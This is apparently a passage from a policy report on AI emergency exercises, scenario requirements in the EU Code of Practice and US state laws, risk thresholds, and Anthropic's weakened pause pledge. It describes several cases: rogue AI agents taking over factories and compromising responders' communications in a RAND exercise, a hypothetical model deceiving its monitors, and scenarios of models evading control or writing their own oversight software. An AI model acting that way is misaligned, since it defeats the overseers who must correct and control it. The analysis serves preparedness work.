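Other exercises cover several years instead of one crisis. In Intelligence Rising, four teams represent two countries and two technology companies that are competing to build extremely powerful AI. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others will do. The facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling a die.

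*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, four of them for AI companies. Players in company roles often stressed safety when talking to governments but gave it low priority internally. Teams frequently stole one another's models or research secrets, and the victims often did not find out until late in the game. Pausing development before AI reached human level often prevented a catastrophe, and good outcomes almost always required cooperation between rivals.

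The players neglected safety although they had no shares or jobs at stake in these companies, which could mean that competition alone is enough to cause this behaviour. But each team's victory conditions also reward racing, so the rules might produce this result whatever real executives would do.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, runs a similar game in which one player plays the AI. Adler describes playing this role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each 30-minute round represents a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable, including at training its successors. One difficulty, Adler points out, is that a superintelligent AI would make better plans than the person playing it.

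AI Futures Project sees the game partly as a way to check whether a scenario makes sense. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that because each player pursues the goals of a role, the story is less likely to depend on someone ignoring their own interests. A reader commenting on the essay objects that real leaders may act out of ego or on a whim. An exercise for a developer has the same weakness if every executive in it behaves sensibly.

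### When players learn the designer's assumptions

A more general objection to these games is that players may come away with the designer's beliefs and mistake them for lessons from experience. The three lead facilitators of Intelligence Rising helped design the game, ran it, decided the outcomes of players' actions and co-wrote the review. They acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly.

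The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would conclude it might be faster than they had thought. Players who reached that conclusion were therefore responding to a design choice. The faster pace turned out to be more accurate than the designers' own forecasts. They were less successful at predicting which companies would matter, since the game focused on large firms and gave start-ups only a minor role.

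Players also bring their own assumptions to a game. In Intelligence Rising, players representing China took AI safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States. But none of the 35 in-person games took place in China, and most were in Britain or the United States, so the result may show how Western players imagine Chinese leaders. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to a president of the other.

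Some of RAND's findings also depend more on the script than others. Players who hear that rogue AI agents have taken over factories will naturally ask for ways to fight the agents, so their request is weak evidence that governments need such capabilities. The conflict between deterring China and asking for its help is more informative, because the players had to identify it themselves.

A designer's choices can greatly affect a game's outcome, as a test by Hogan and Brennen illustrates. Their software, Snow Globe, uses language models to play open-ended games. In the test, the models played the leaders of two invented countries in a dispute over a province, and one sentence in each leader's instructions largely determined whether there was a war. Armed conflict broke out in one of 20 games when both leaders were instructed to avoid war at all costs, and in 14 of 20 when both were instructed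 to pursue their national goals even if this meant war. Hogan and Brennen take this difference as a sign of realism, though they warn against relying on the exact numbers.

Language models could still help a developer look for gaps. Snow Globe can play a HAIWIRE game in under a minute, so a company could try hundreds of injects and keep the most difficult ones for its staff. The model's answers are less useful for predicting how people would respond. In the chess robot game, the model's response included promises of an apology, an investigation, a possible recall, better training and complete openness, and the game did not require a choice between them. Real managers have limited time and may have a lawyer advising against an apology.

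The best protection is to vary the exercise and the people who write it. RAND plans to rerun its scenario with changes, such as giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly. If they still struggled, faster identification would look less valuable than the first players thought. A developer could also ask an outside assessor to write one inject and keep it secret from everyone, including the chief executive.

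### Whether exercises improve the response

An exercise can change people's beliefs, their plans, or how well they respond to a real incident. Most of the evidence on AI exercises is about beliefs and plans.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players sometimes changed their beliefs considerably and became more humble about strategy. They base this on facilitators' impressions during and immediately after the games, and say that a separate study is using surveys and interviews. Facilitators filled in the documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games. The changed beliefs are also not necessarily better. The AI Futures Project warns that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of events they can easily imagine, and a vivid exercise makes an event easier to imagine.

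CISA's draft playbook is the best example of a plan, since a second group of players tried to use it. RAND's reports list many plans and abilities that players wanted, but wanting a plan during an exercise doesn't show that it would work.

Cybersecurity has a longer record of tabletop exercises than AI does. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Angafor, Yevseyeva and He's 2020 review of tabletop exercises for incident response training as an example of their successful use. The review supports using the exercises to teach people what to do, but it is weaker evidence that a company would contain a real attack sooner.

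Preparation can fail when the emergency differs from the plan, as it did in the UK with COVID-19. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note that pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for asymptomatic spread, which was central to COVID-19. More practice with the influenza scenario would have made officials better at carrying out the wrong plan. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

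AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A hospital sees infectious diseases every year and can compare its exercises with real outbreaks, but a developer may never have faced the incident it is rehearsing. Its models also change, so a response that worked in an exercise may be out of date within months. In a loss-of-control incident, the AI might also interfere with the response. Some players in RAND's exercise realised that the rogue agents had probably compromised the communication systems the players were counting on.

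A developer could still measure how quickly alerts reach someone with the power to stop a training run. It could plant 20 realistic alerts in its monitoring system over several months and time each one, then run an exercise with half its monitoring teams and plant another 20. If the typical time fell from three hours to 40 minutes only in the teams that had practised, the exercise probably helped. But the trial would not test whether executives would make a good decision once an alert reached them.

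### Deciding what to prepare for

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way for governments to prepare without predicting which AI crisis will occur. They start with four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. Within each kind, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario for every combination, which gives up to eight scenarios per threat. They wanted to avoid the bias in an older set of American planning scenarios, where 12 of the 15 were about terrorism.

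They then ask which government capabilities each scenario would require. A capability combines an action with a target, such as containing a model already in use. For each scenario, raters judge whether the capability applies, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from one to three. A government can then apply its own decision rule, such as a "no-regret" rule that counts the scenarios in which a capability scores at least two for effectiveness and no more than two for side effects.

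In a pilot, mobilising government institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top of the response capabilities under most scoring rules. But when only capabilities that could stop the crisis were counted, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model in use qualified in 32%, the highest share. This suggests practising coordination often and containment thoroughly. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could make the response fail.

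The pilot is too small to settle any government's priorities. The researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, did the rating themselves and rated each one no more than twice. They say they consider the ranking tentative. A developer could also use the method. It could list its own capabilities, such as withdrawing a model or reaching every cloud partner at night, and use the exercises to check whether it has them, because the ratings alone would only record what managers believe.

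Other proposals focus on the plans and institutions that exercises would test. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government hold regular drills and revise its plans when a drill reveals a problem. It also recommends a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency. In the paper's loss-of-control scenario, worried employees at a developer could have warned the government but did not know whom to contact. A simple exercise could test the hotline by having someone call it.

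For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. Incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but not in the top ten for importance. A similar ranking seems about right for exercises, which are cheap enough to be worth holding even if they prevent only a small share of the harm. Some of the contributors work for Irregular, the security company involved in Meta's August incident, and the company could profit from several of the other recommendations.

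Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, doubt that governments alone can manage the risks of advanced AI in time. They drew on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research to examine how business and civil society could help.

China's existing guidance on generative AI emergencies sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) propose that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers maintain frontier safety frameworks. These measures would cover the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire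 escapes.

That emphasis makes sense for irreversible disasters. But a framework depends on people acting when a model crosses a threshold, so Chinese regulators could also require developers to rehearse that response in the first phase.

Few countries seem ready to organise such exercises internationally. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries' arrangements up to August 2026. It found particular gaps in emergency response, learning from past incidents and cross-border exercises. Fewer than 30% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Better reporting would also let exercise designers base more of their injects on incidents and near misses elsewhere.

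## Scenario duties in the EU Code of Practice and US state laws

The European Union's Code of Practice is the only one of the main rules for frontier developers in Europe and the United States that calls for scenarios, and it leaves their number and content largely to the company. California, New York and Illinois have laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. None of these rules requires a reverse stress test or a safety drill.

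The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to do this. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code's chairs and vice-chairs, whom the European Commission appointed as independent experts, describe it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

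### What signatories promise

A signatory has to complete the full process at least once before it puts a model on the EU market:

1. **Identify the risks.** Four are always on the list: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company also has to look for others, such as risks to democratic processes.
2. **Write scenarios** for each risk.
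3. **Analyse each risk.** The company tests the model, gathers other evidence, works out how the harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity.
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable,** with a safety margin. If it isn't, the company has to reduce the risk before going ahead.
5. **Report to the AI Office,** the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

The EU Code's measure on scenarios is one sentence long. Signatories "will develop appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each risk, and the number and level of detail must also be appropriate. The glossary defines these as scenarios "in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. A company could argue that one paragraph per risk is enough, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to accept that.

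The measure on modelling is more demanding because the company has to build on its scenarios and use methods that are at least "state-of-the-art". The glossary describes risk modelling as "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". The "state-of-the-art" standard will be hard to apply while experts disagree about which methods meet it.

The estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate". In the earlier blackout example, a company could reasonably call the risk "low" whether or not safety teams were short-staffed, so the rating would not show the staffing problem.

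Scenarios also affect how much testing a model gets. Testers have to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario would be. But a developer can skip outside evaluation for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. One condition is that the developer foresees no materially different scenario, which gives it a reason not to think of new ones. The incentive is fairly weak, because the new model must also score at most slightly higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences that would materially raise the risk.

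### Backward reasoning, governance failures and exercises

The Code does not require signatories to model in a particular direction. A fault tree, which works backwards from an outcome, would be as acceptable as an event tree, which works forwards from an initiating event.

The Model Report, which the company sends to the AI Office, involves backward reasoning more directly. In it, the company must explain why the risk is acceptable and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that explanation would no longer hold. To write a good list, someone has to assume that the explanation has failed and ask why. If one of the conditions later comes true, the company has to update the report. Calder, the invented developer, could list "the testers did not finish all 50 tasks". It could instead list only technical conditions, such as a new jailbreak, and omit any that involve its managers.

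The company also has to assess its own framework at least once a year. It must record each time it broke its rules, explain why, and make a plan if it risks doing so again. Calder's reverse stress test would fit well here, because its endpoint was a release above the company's own limit. However, a company that has never noticed a breach could easily write that it expects none.

After a serious incident, signatories must send the AI Office a root cause analysis that covers any failed safeguards. The glossary's definition of safeguards includes governance measures, so the analysis could cover a manager's failure to pass on a warning. Such an analysis would reason backward about a governance breakdown, but only after the harm had occurred.

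The Code has little else on failures by a company's leaders. It names senior management among the possible "insider threats", a category that covers hostile acts and accidental leaks. Its list of risk sources, which is explicitly incomplete, includes poor security and the level of human oversight of a model. Neither the category nor the list mentions a well-meaning chief executive who overrules a warning to meet a launch date.

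The Code doesn't mention tabletop exercises or drills. Its closest measures are frequent red teaming of networks and buildings and a security team that can respond quickly to a breach. The executives who own the risks must also manage the response to serious incidents, but the Code doesn't require them to practise it.

The Code addresses late testing by requiring that evaluators have enough time to do competent work. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 working days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Calder's testers had four weeks, or 20 working days, and still ran out of time, so an inspector who relied on that figure would have missed the problem.

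### Responsibility and incident reports

The section on responsibility closely follows the three lines model. The AI Office will presume that a company complies if a board committee oversees systemic risk, the heads of research or product own it, and another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they manage it. That executive must not also run research or product development. A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar position, reports to the board on whether these arrangements work.

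In 2024, Anthropic's chief science officer was also its Responsible Scaling Officer, an arrangement that would probably not have qualified for this presumption. A company can divide the work differently if it can show that responsibilities are clear, but the presumption still gives developers a good reason to appoint the auditors Schuett recommended.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Two days is very short if staff have never practised reporting such incidents to senior managers.

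### METR's sample framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a scenario process based on the Code might look like. METR wrote it in August 2025 from the point of view of an imaginary developer, using the Code as its main source. METR warns that the draft may not fully comply and does not necessarily represent METR's idea of a good framework.

For a cyberattack on a power grid, the process would run roughly as follows:

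| Stage | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| **Risk** | Cyber offence, which is always selected |
| **Capability limit** | The model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours |
| **Scenario** | An AI system studies a grid's networks, finds weaknesses and attacks several substations at once. Large population centres lose power for more than a week. |
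| **Estimate** | A score, matrix or probability that combines the scenario with test results, incident reports and other evidence |
| **Safeguards above the limit** | Strong protection against theft of the model before developing it, then identity checks on customers and monitoring for misuse before outside release |

METR leaves the damage in the scenario as "$X billion" for the developer to fill in and supplies no probabilities, so the developer still has to do the most difficult part of the work. The decision also depends heavily on the capability limit, which a developer can measure without a scenario. A company could therefore complete every row and find that the scenario had not changed its decision.

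METR offers 17 example scenarios and notes that a framework need not include them. They cover cyberattacks, weapons, automated AI research and deceptive models, but not harmful manipulation. Most begin with an attacker or a misbehaving model, and none involves a manager who hides a test result or overrules a warning. In the scenario closest to a governance breakdown, a model does much of an AI company's work and has also written most of the software that oversees it.

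The sample also has a section called "Serious incident response readiness". Like the Code, it covers finding, documenting and reporting incidents but doesn't require a rehearsal of the response. A developer that copied the sample would therefore have a reporting procedure it had never tested.

### Who has signed, and who enforces the Act

By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, although its own framework works backward from catastrophic outcomes more than the Code requires.

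Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but must show compliance in another way. The European Commission (2025) says providers can rely on the chapter to meet the Act's obligations on systemic risk, but following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, even for signatories.

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026, which ended the grace period for new models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

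Any fine would be for breaking the Act, which does not mention the Code's scenarios. A signatory with thin scenarios would have trouble using the Code as a defence, but the Commission would still have to show that the company had failed to assess its risks.

### Three state laws without a scenario duty

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share much of their text. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

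| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| **Scenarios** | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| **Exercises or drills** | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| **Internal governance** | Framework must describe it | Framework must describe it | Framework must describe it, and an outside auditor assesses it |
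| **Outside audit** | No duty | No duty | Every year |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, responding to critical safety incidents and "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A developer could meet the governance requirement with a paragraph describing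 a committee. It could also use scenarios to set its thresholds, as Meta does, but the law doesn't require this.

SB 53 could still make a drill compulsory, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. If the framework promises a yearly drill and the company skips it, California's attorney general can sue. The company must also publish its reasons within 30 days of materially changing the framework. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to be more careful about dropping its yearly drills, though it had only recommended them. The drawback is that cautious lawyers will advise companies to promise as little as possible in their frameworks.

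The law's protections for employees may do more to address governance breakdowns. Large developers in California must have an anonymous reporting channel for staff who work on these risks, and must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A report that accuses an officer or director does not have to go to that person. One of Calder's testers could have used this channel to bypass the manager who withheld the score, although the officers and directors might not have seen the report until after the launch. Illinois has a similar rule.

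New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts.

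Unlike the others, New York's amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) places the new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office can consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could probably use this power to ask developers whether they hold exercises and what they learned, but it is much less clear whether it could order an exercise.

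The 72-hour deadline may also push companies to practise. Suppose an analyst at Calder reports on Monday morning that a model has deceived its monitors during ordinary work, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a manager closes the report as a duplicate. If Calder counts as having learned the facts on Monday, its report to New York is due on Thursday morning. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's early warnings had not reached the responsible leaders after more than a month, a delay that would miss both New York's deadline and California's.

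Illinois goes furthest on governance. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires yearly audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* contrasts with the California and New York laws. The disclosure and whistleblower duties start in 2027 and the framework and audit duties in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

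The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". At Calder, that assessment should have revealed that nobody knew whether a deputy could halt a launch. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. The auditor does not have to test the controls with a drill, but could reasonably ask to see the record of one.

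A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face it. The company would probably worry more about a published audit that found its head of safety had no power.

### Who could stop a release

Under the EU Code, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It normally gives the AI Office its full report by the day of release, but it can take up to 15 more working days if it supplies an interim version and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim version must give the reasons for releasing the model but can omit the results of the risk modelling, so regulators may not see those results until three weeks after release. The Commission can then use its powers under the AI Act to require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

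The state laws give officials no power to block a model because of a scenario or a bad test result. New York and Illinois prohibit large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement mainly covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. The fine for failing to file one is $1,000 a day.

Illinois's auditors cannot veto a release either. If Calder released its model above the limit in March 2028, it would break its own framework and could be fined, but the auditor might not examine the decision until months later, when customers were already using the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported, so they were willing to accept this kind of outside check.

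## From scenario results to release and training decisions

A scenario exercise can uncover a serious weakness without leading to any change, because few of the proposals require anyone to act on the result. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group that reviews the evidence, and each signatory of the EU Code decides for itself whether a risk is acceptable.

A bank has less choice. The US Federal Reserve sets each large bank a "stress capital buffer", which depends mostly on how far the bank's capital ratio falls in a supervisory stress test. If the ratio drops from 13% to 9%, the bank has to hold a buffer of roughly four percentage points above its minimum, even if its managers think the scenario was unrealistic. A bank that later dips into the buffer has to restrict its dividends and bonuses.

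Extra capital cannot undo an irreversible harm, so the closest equivalent for an AI developer would be a rule that a bad result raises the standard its safeguards must meet and requires the developer to wait until they meet it.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also suggests financial incentives. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger action and what they would do. A company could post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when the trigger in its plan was met. Companies with poor plans could face more audits or higher capital requirements. The bond would work only if outsiders could tell that the trigger had been met, and only if losing it cost the company more than delaying a release.

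### Thresholds fixed in advance

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, set out a rule that ties safeguards to risk. It has four parts:

1. **Risk tolerance.** The developer commits to a level of risk that it will not exceed, ideally a probability multiplied by a severity, per year. If the severity is hard to measure, the developer can describe a scenario and limit its probability. One example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.
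2. **Key risk indicators.** These are measurable signs of danger, mainly scores on capability tests. They can also come from outside the company, such as a rise in criminals' use of AI.
3. **Key control indicators.** These measure how well the safeguards work, for instance how often users get round a model's refusals.
4. **Paired thresholds.** If a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the matching control indicator must reach its own. If it can't, the developer puts development on hold until it can.

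In an invented example from Campos and colleagues, a company whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must protect the model to security level 3 on a scale of defences against theft. This requirement is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

The tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. A developer with a fixed tolerance and weak safeguards can stay within that tolerance only by limiting what its models are able to do. Campos and colleagues think developers are often in this position, because few safeguards exist for the most serious risks.

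Scenario results affect release and training decisions through the risk model, which connects the thresholds to the tolerance. If an exercise shows that the risk model is wrong, the developer has to recalculate the thresholds, and a safeguard that was previously good enough may no longer be. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this work before the final training run, partly because there is less pressure to meet a release deadline then. They concede that current methods make it hard to link a test score to a level of risk.

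### When one safeguard carries the whole case

Suppose Calder, the invented developer, will tolerate a 1% annual chance that attackers use its new model to cause $500 million in damage. The model needs safeguards because its hacking score has passed the risk threshold. Calder expects 20 serious attempts a year. A filter refuses harmful requests, and a monitoring team closes the accounts of attackers who get past it. An attempt that gets past both has a 4% chance of causing that much damage.

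Calder believes that the monitoring team catches 90% of the attackers the filter misses. The filter then has to stop at least 87.5% of attempts, because 20 × 12.5% × 10% × 4% = 1%. In tests it stops 90%, so Calder schedules the release.

A few weeks before the launch, Calder runs a reverse stress test that starts from a completed attack. When someone asks why the monitoring team saw nothing, a team member explains that they review only conversations the filter flagged, so they would never see an attacker whose requests didn't trigger it. Monitoring therefore adds almost no protection beyond the filter, and the case for release has depended entirely on the filter.

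| | Share of missed attackers that monitoring catches | Filter must stop at least | Filter stops | Chance of the attack per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the exercise** | 90% (assumed) | 87.5% | 90% | 0.8% | Release |
| **After the exercise** | 0% | 98.75% | 90% | About 8% | Wait |
| **Ten weeks later** | 80% | 93.75% | 95% | 0.8% | Release |

Calder spends the ten weeks improving the filter and giving the monitoring team access to every conversation. Calder had set the tolerance and the method of calculation before the exercise, so one new fact about monitoring was enough to delay the release without an argument. Otherwise, the launch manager could have called the monitoring problem a known limitation and promised to fix it after the release.

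A higher threshold also takes longer to test. To show with 95% confidence that a filter stops at least 87.5% of attacks, testers need 23 representative attacks without a failure. For 98.75%, they need about 240.

One weakness of the rule is that a manager could influence the expert estimates it relies on. If a manager had persuaded the experts that attempts that beat both safeguards succeed one time in 200 instead of one time in 25, the old filter would have met the 1% limit on its own, and there would have been no delay.

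### Whether thresholds should decide or only inform

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends against letting a risk threshold determine a decision, partly because of the temptation to produce low estimates. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold limits what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards. The paper recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk.

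They still want companies to set risk thresholds. A company that decides beforehand how much risk is too much will find it harder to call a high estimate acceptable afterwards. Risk thresholds also help companies compare dangers. Without them, a developer might tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons only because different teams chose the capability limits.

Choosing the number is difficult, and other industries haven't agreed on one. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Many industries use two limits instead of one. An activity can't go ahead if its risk is above the upper limit. If the risk is between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

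A threshold can also affect a decision without settling it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing one could trigger deeper tests by outsiders, or require the company to notify its board or a regulator, which might have a veto. They also suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, which makes it harder for one person to push the total estimate down. But in the blackout example, separate estimates also hid the short-staffing that linked the steps, so somebody would still have to examine the whole chain.

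Both proposals derive capability thresholds from a level of acceptable risk, but Campos and colleagues are stricter. The difference matters most when an estimate implies that a project should stop and executives doubt the estimate. The stricter rule requires the project to wait anyway, while the looser one lets executives weigh the estimate against other considerations, including whether a competitor is about to release a similar model.

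A sensible compromise would be to hold the model by default and let only the board lift the hold, in writing. Executives who distrust an estimate would then have to explain why. Calder's executives would have struggled to do so, because even if the experts had overstated attackers' chances fourfold, the risk with the old filter would have been about 2%, still twice the limit.

### Testing a decision across many futures

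Changing one number in this way is a small version of robust decision making. Mengesha contrasts it with "predict-then-act" planning, which relies on one forecast. People who cannot agree on the forecast may not act at all, and the plan fails if they agree on a wrong one. Robust decision making tests each option in hundreds of plausible futures to find the conditions in which it fails.

Calder could apply this to its release after the ten weeks of repairs. The best estimates give a risk of 0.8%, but three of them are doubtful: the number of attempts, the share of missed attackers that monitoring catches, and the chance that an attempt succeeds if it beats both safeguards. Calder tries three values for each, which gives 27 futures:

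- 5, 20 or 80 attempts a year
- Monitoring that catches 0%, 50% or 80% of the attackers the filter misses
- A 1%, 4% or 10% chance of success

The developer compares a general release with a release only to customers whose identity it has checked. It assumes that the restricted release would cut the number of attempts by 90%.

The general release stays within the 1% limit in only 12 of the 27 futures, although it passed on the best estimates. The restricted release stays within the limit in 24. Its three failures all occur in futures where monitoring catches at most half of the missed attackers and there would be 80 attempts a year without the identity checks. Calder could therefore start with identity-checked customers, count the attempts, and agree beforehand to tighten access if they rise.

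This avoids an argument about which forecast is right, but it still requires judgement. The 27 futures are not equally likely, and someone chose the ranges. If Calder had left out the case of 80 attempts, the restricted release would have passed every test. The method also doesn't determine how many failures are too many. It works best as a check on a threshold. If a model passes on the best estimates but fails in most nearby futures, the developer has a good reason to wait.

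### Showing safety before starting

An engineer who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil takes a stricter view in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, writing that companies in mature industries do not begin an operation unless they can guarantee its safety at the required level of confidence. By that standard, Calder would need to show that its safeguards worked before it trained the model.

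The essay compares the risk from AI with risks that people accept in other fields. Operators of a well-run refinery routinely accept, very roughly, a one in 10,000 chance per year of a single death from any one source. The physicist Arthur Compton decided that he would leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. In a 2023 survey, AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5% to 10%, more than 10,000 times Compton's limit.

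The engineer admits that the comparison is rough, because it sets the total risk from a whole field against the yearly risk from one plant and leaves out the benefits of AI. NASA is also one exception to the rule about mature industries. It accepts a one in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, and about 1% of crewed launches have failed. But astronauts know the danger and agree to it, while most people exposed to a risky AI model have not been asked for their consent.

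A better objection is that stopping has different effects in the two industries. Keeping a refinery shut protects people nearby from an explosion there, but if one AI developer stops, its competitors may build the same model with weaker safeguards. It's relevant to whether a company should stop alone, but it isn't evidence that any of the models are safe. A government could address the objection by applying the same rule to every developer.

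The essay criticizes the major AI companies because none has published a concrete estimate of its residual risk, the risk left after all its safeguards. Such an estimate would be useful even from a company that rejected the engineer's rule. An outsider could compare it with the company's risk tolerance, if the company had one, and ask why the company was going ahead.

### The weakened pause pledges

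Anthropic once promised something fairly close to the engineer's standard. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to pause training stronger models if its AI scaling outstripped its "ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy paired capability levels with the safeguards required to keep risk acceptable. This resembles the paired thresholds that Campos and colleagues propose, but Anthropic's pairs were not based on a numerical risk tolerance.

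The pledge seems to have affected what the company built. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers, to meet its standard for chemical and biological weapons. It turned on that set of safeguards in May 2025. This is Anthropic's own account, but it is the clearest case here of a threshold fixed in advance changing a developer's work.

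Anthropic removed the pause commitment in version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026. It said it did so partly because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported to find out also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

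Politics was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly and begun to put competitiveness first. It also feared that it could not meet the requirements for stronger models on its own. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of protection against theft "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

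Ambiguous test results are a weak reason for dropping a pause rule. Anthropic says that it applied the stronger safeguards in unclear cases, so the old rule was workable even when results were uncertain. A better explanation is that a developer would struggle to meet the requirements alone. If no available safeguard can reach the control threshold, the developer must stop under the rule, perhaps for years. Anthropic rewrote its policy before reaching the capability levels where those requirements applied, which was more open than quietly setting an easy standard. But it also removed the rule before following it could become very expensive.

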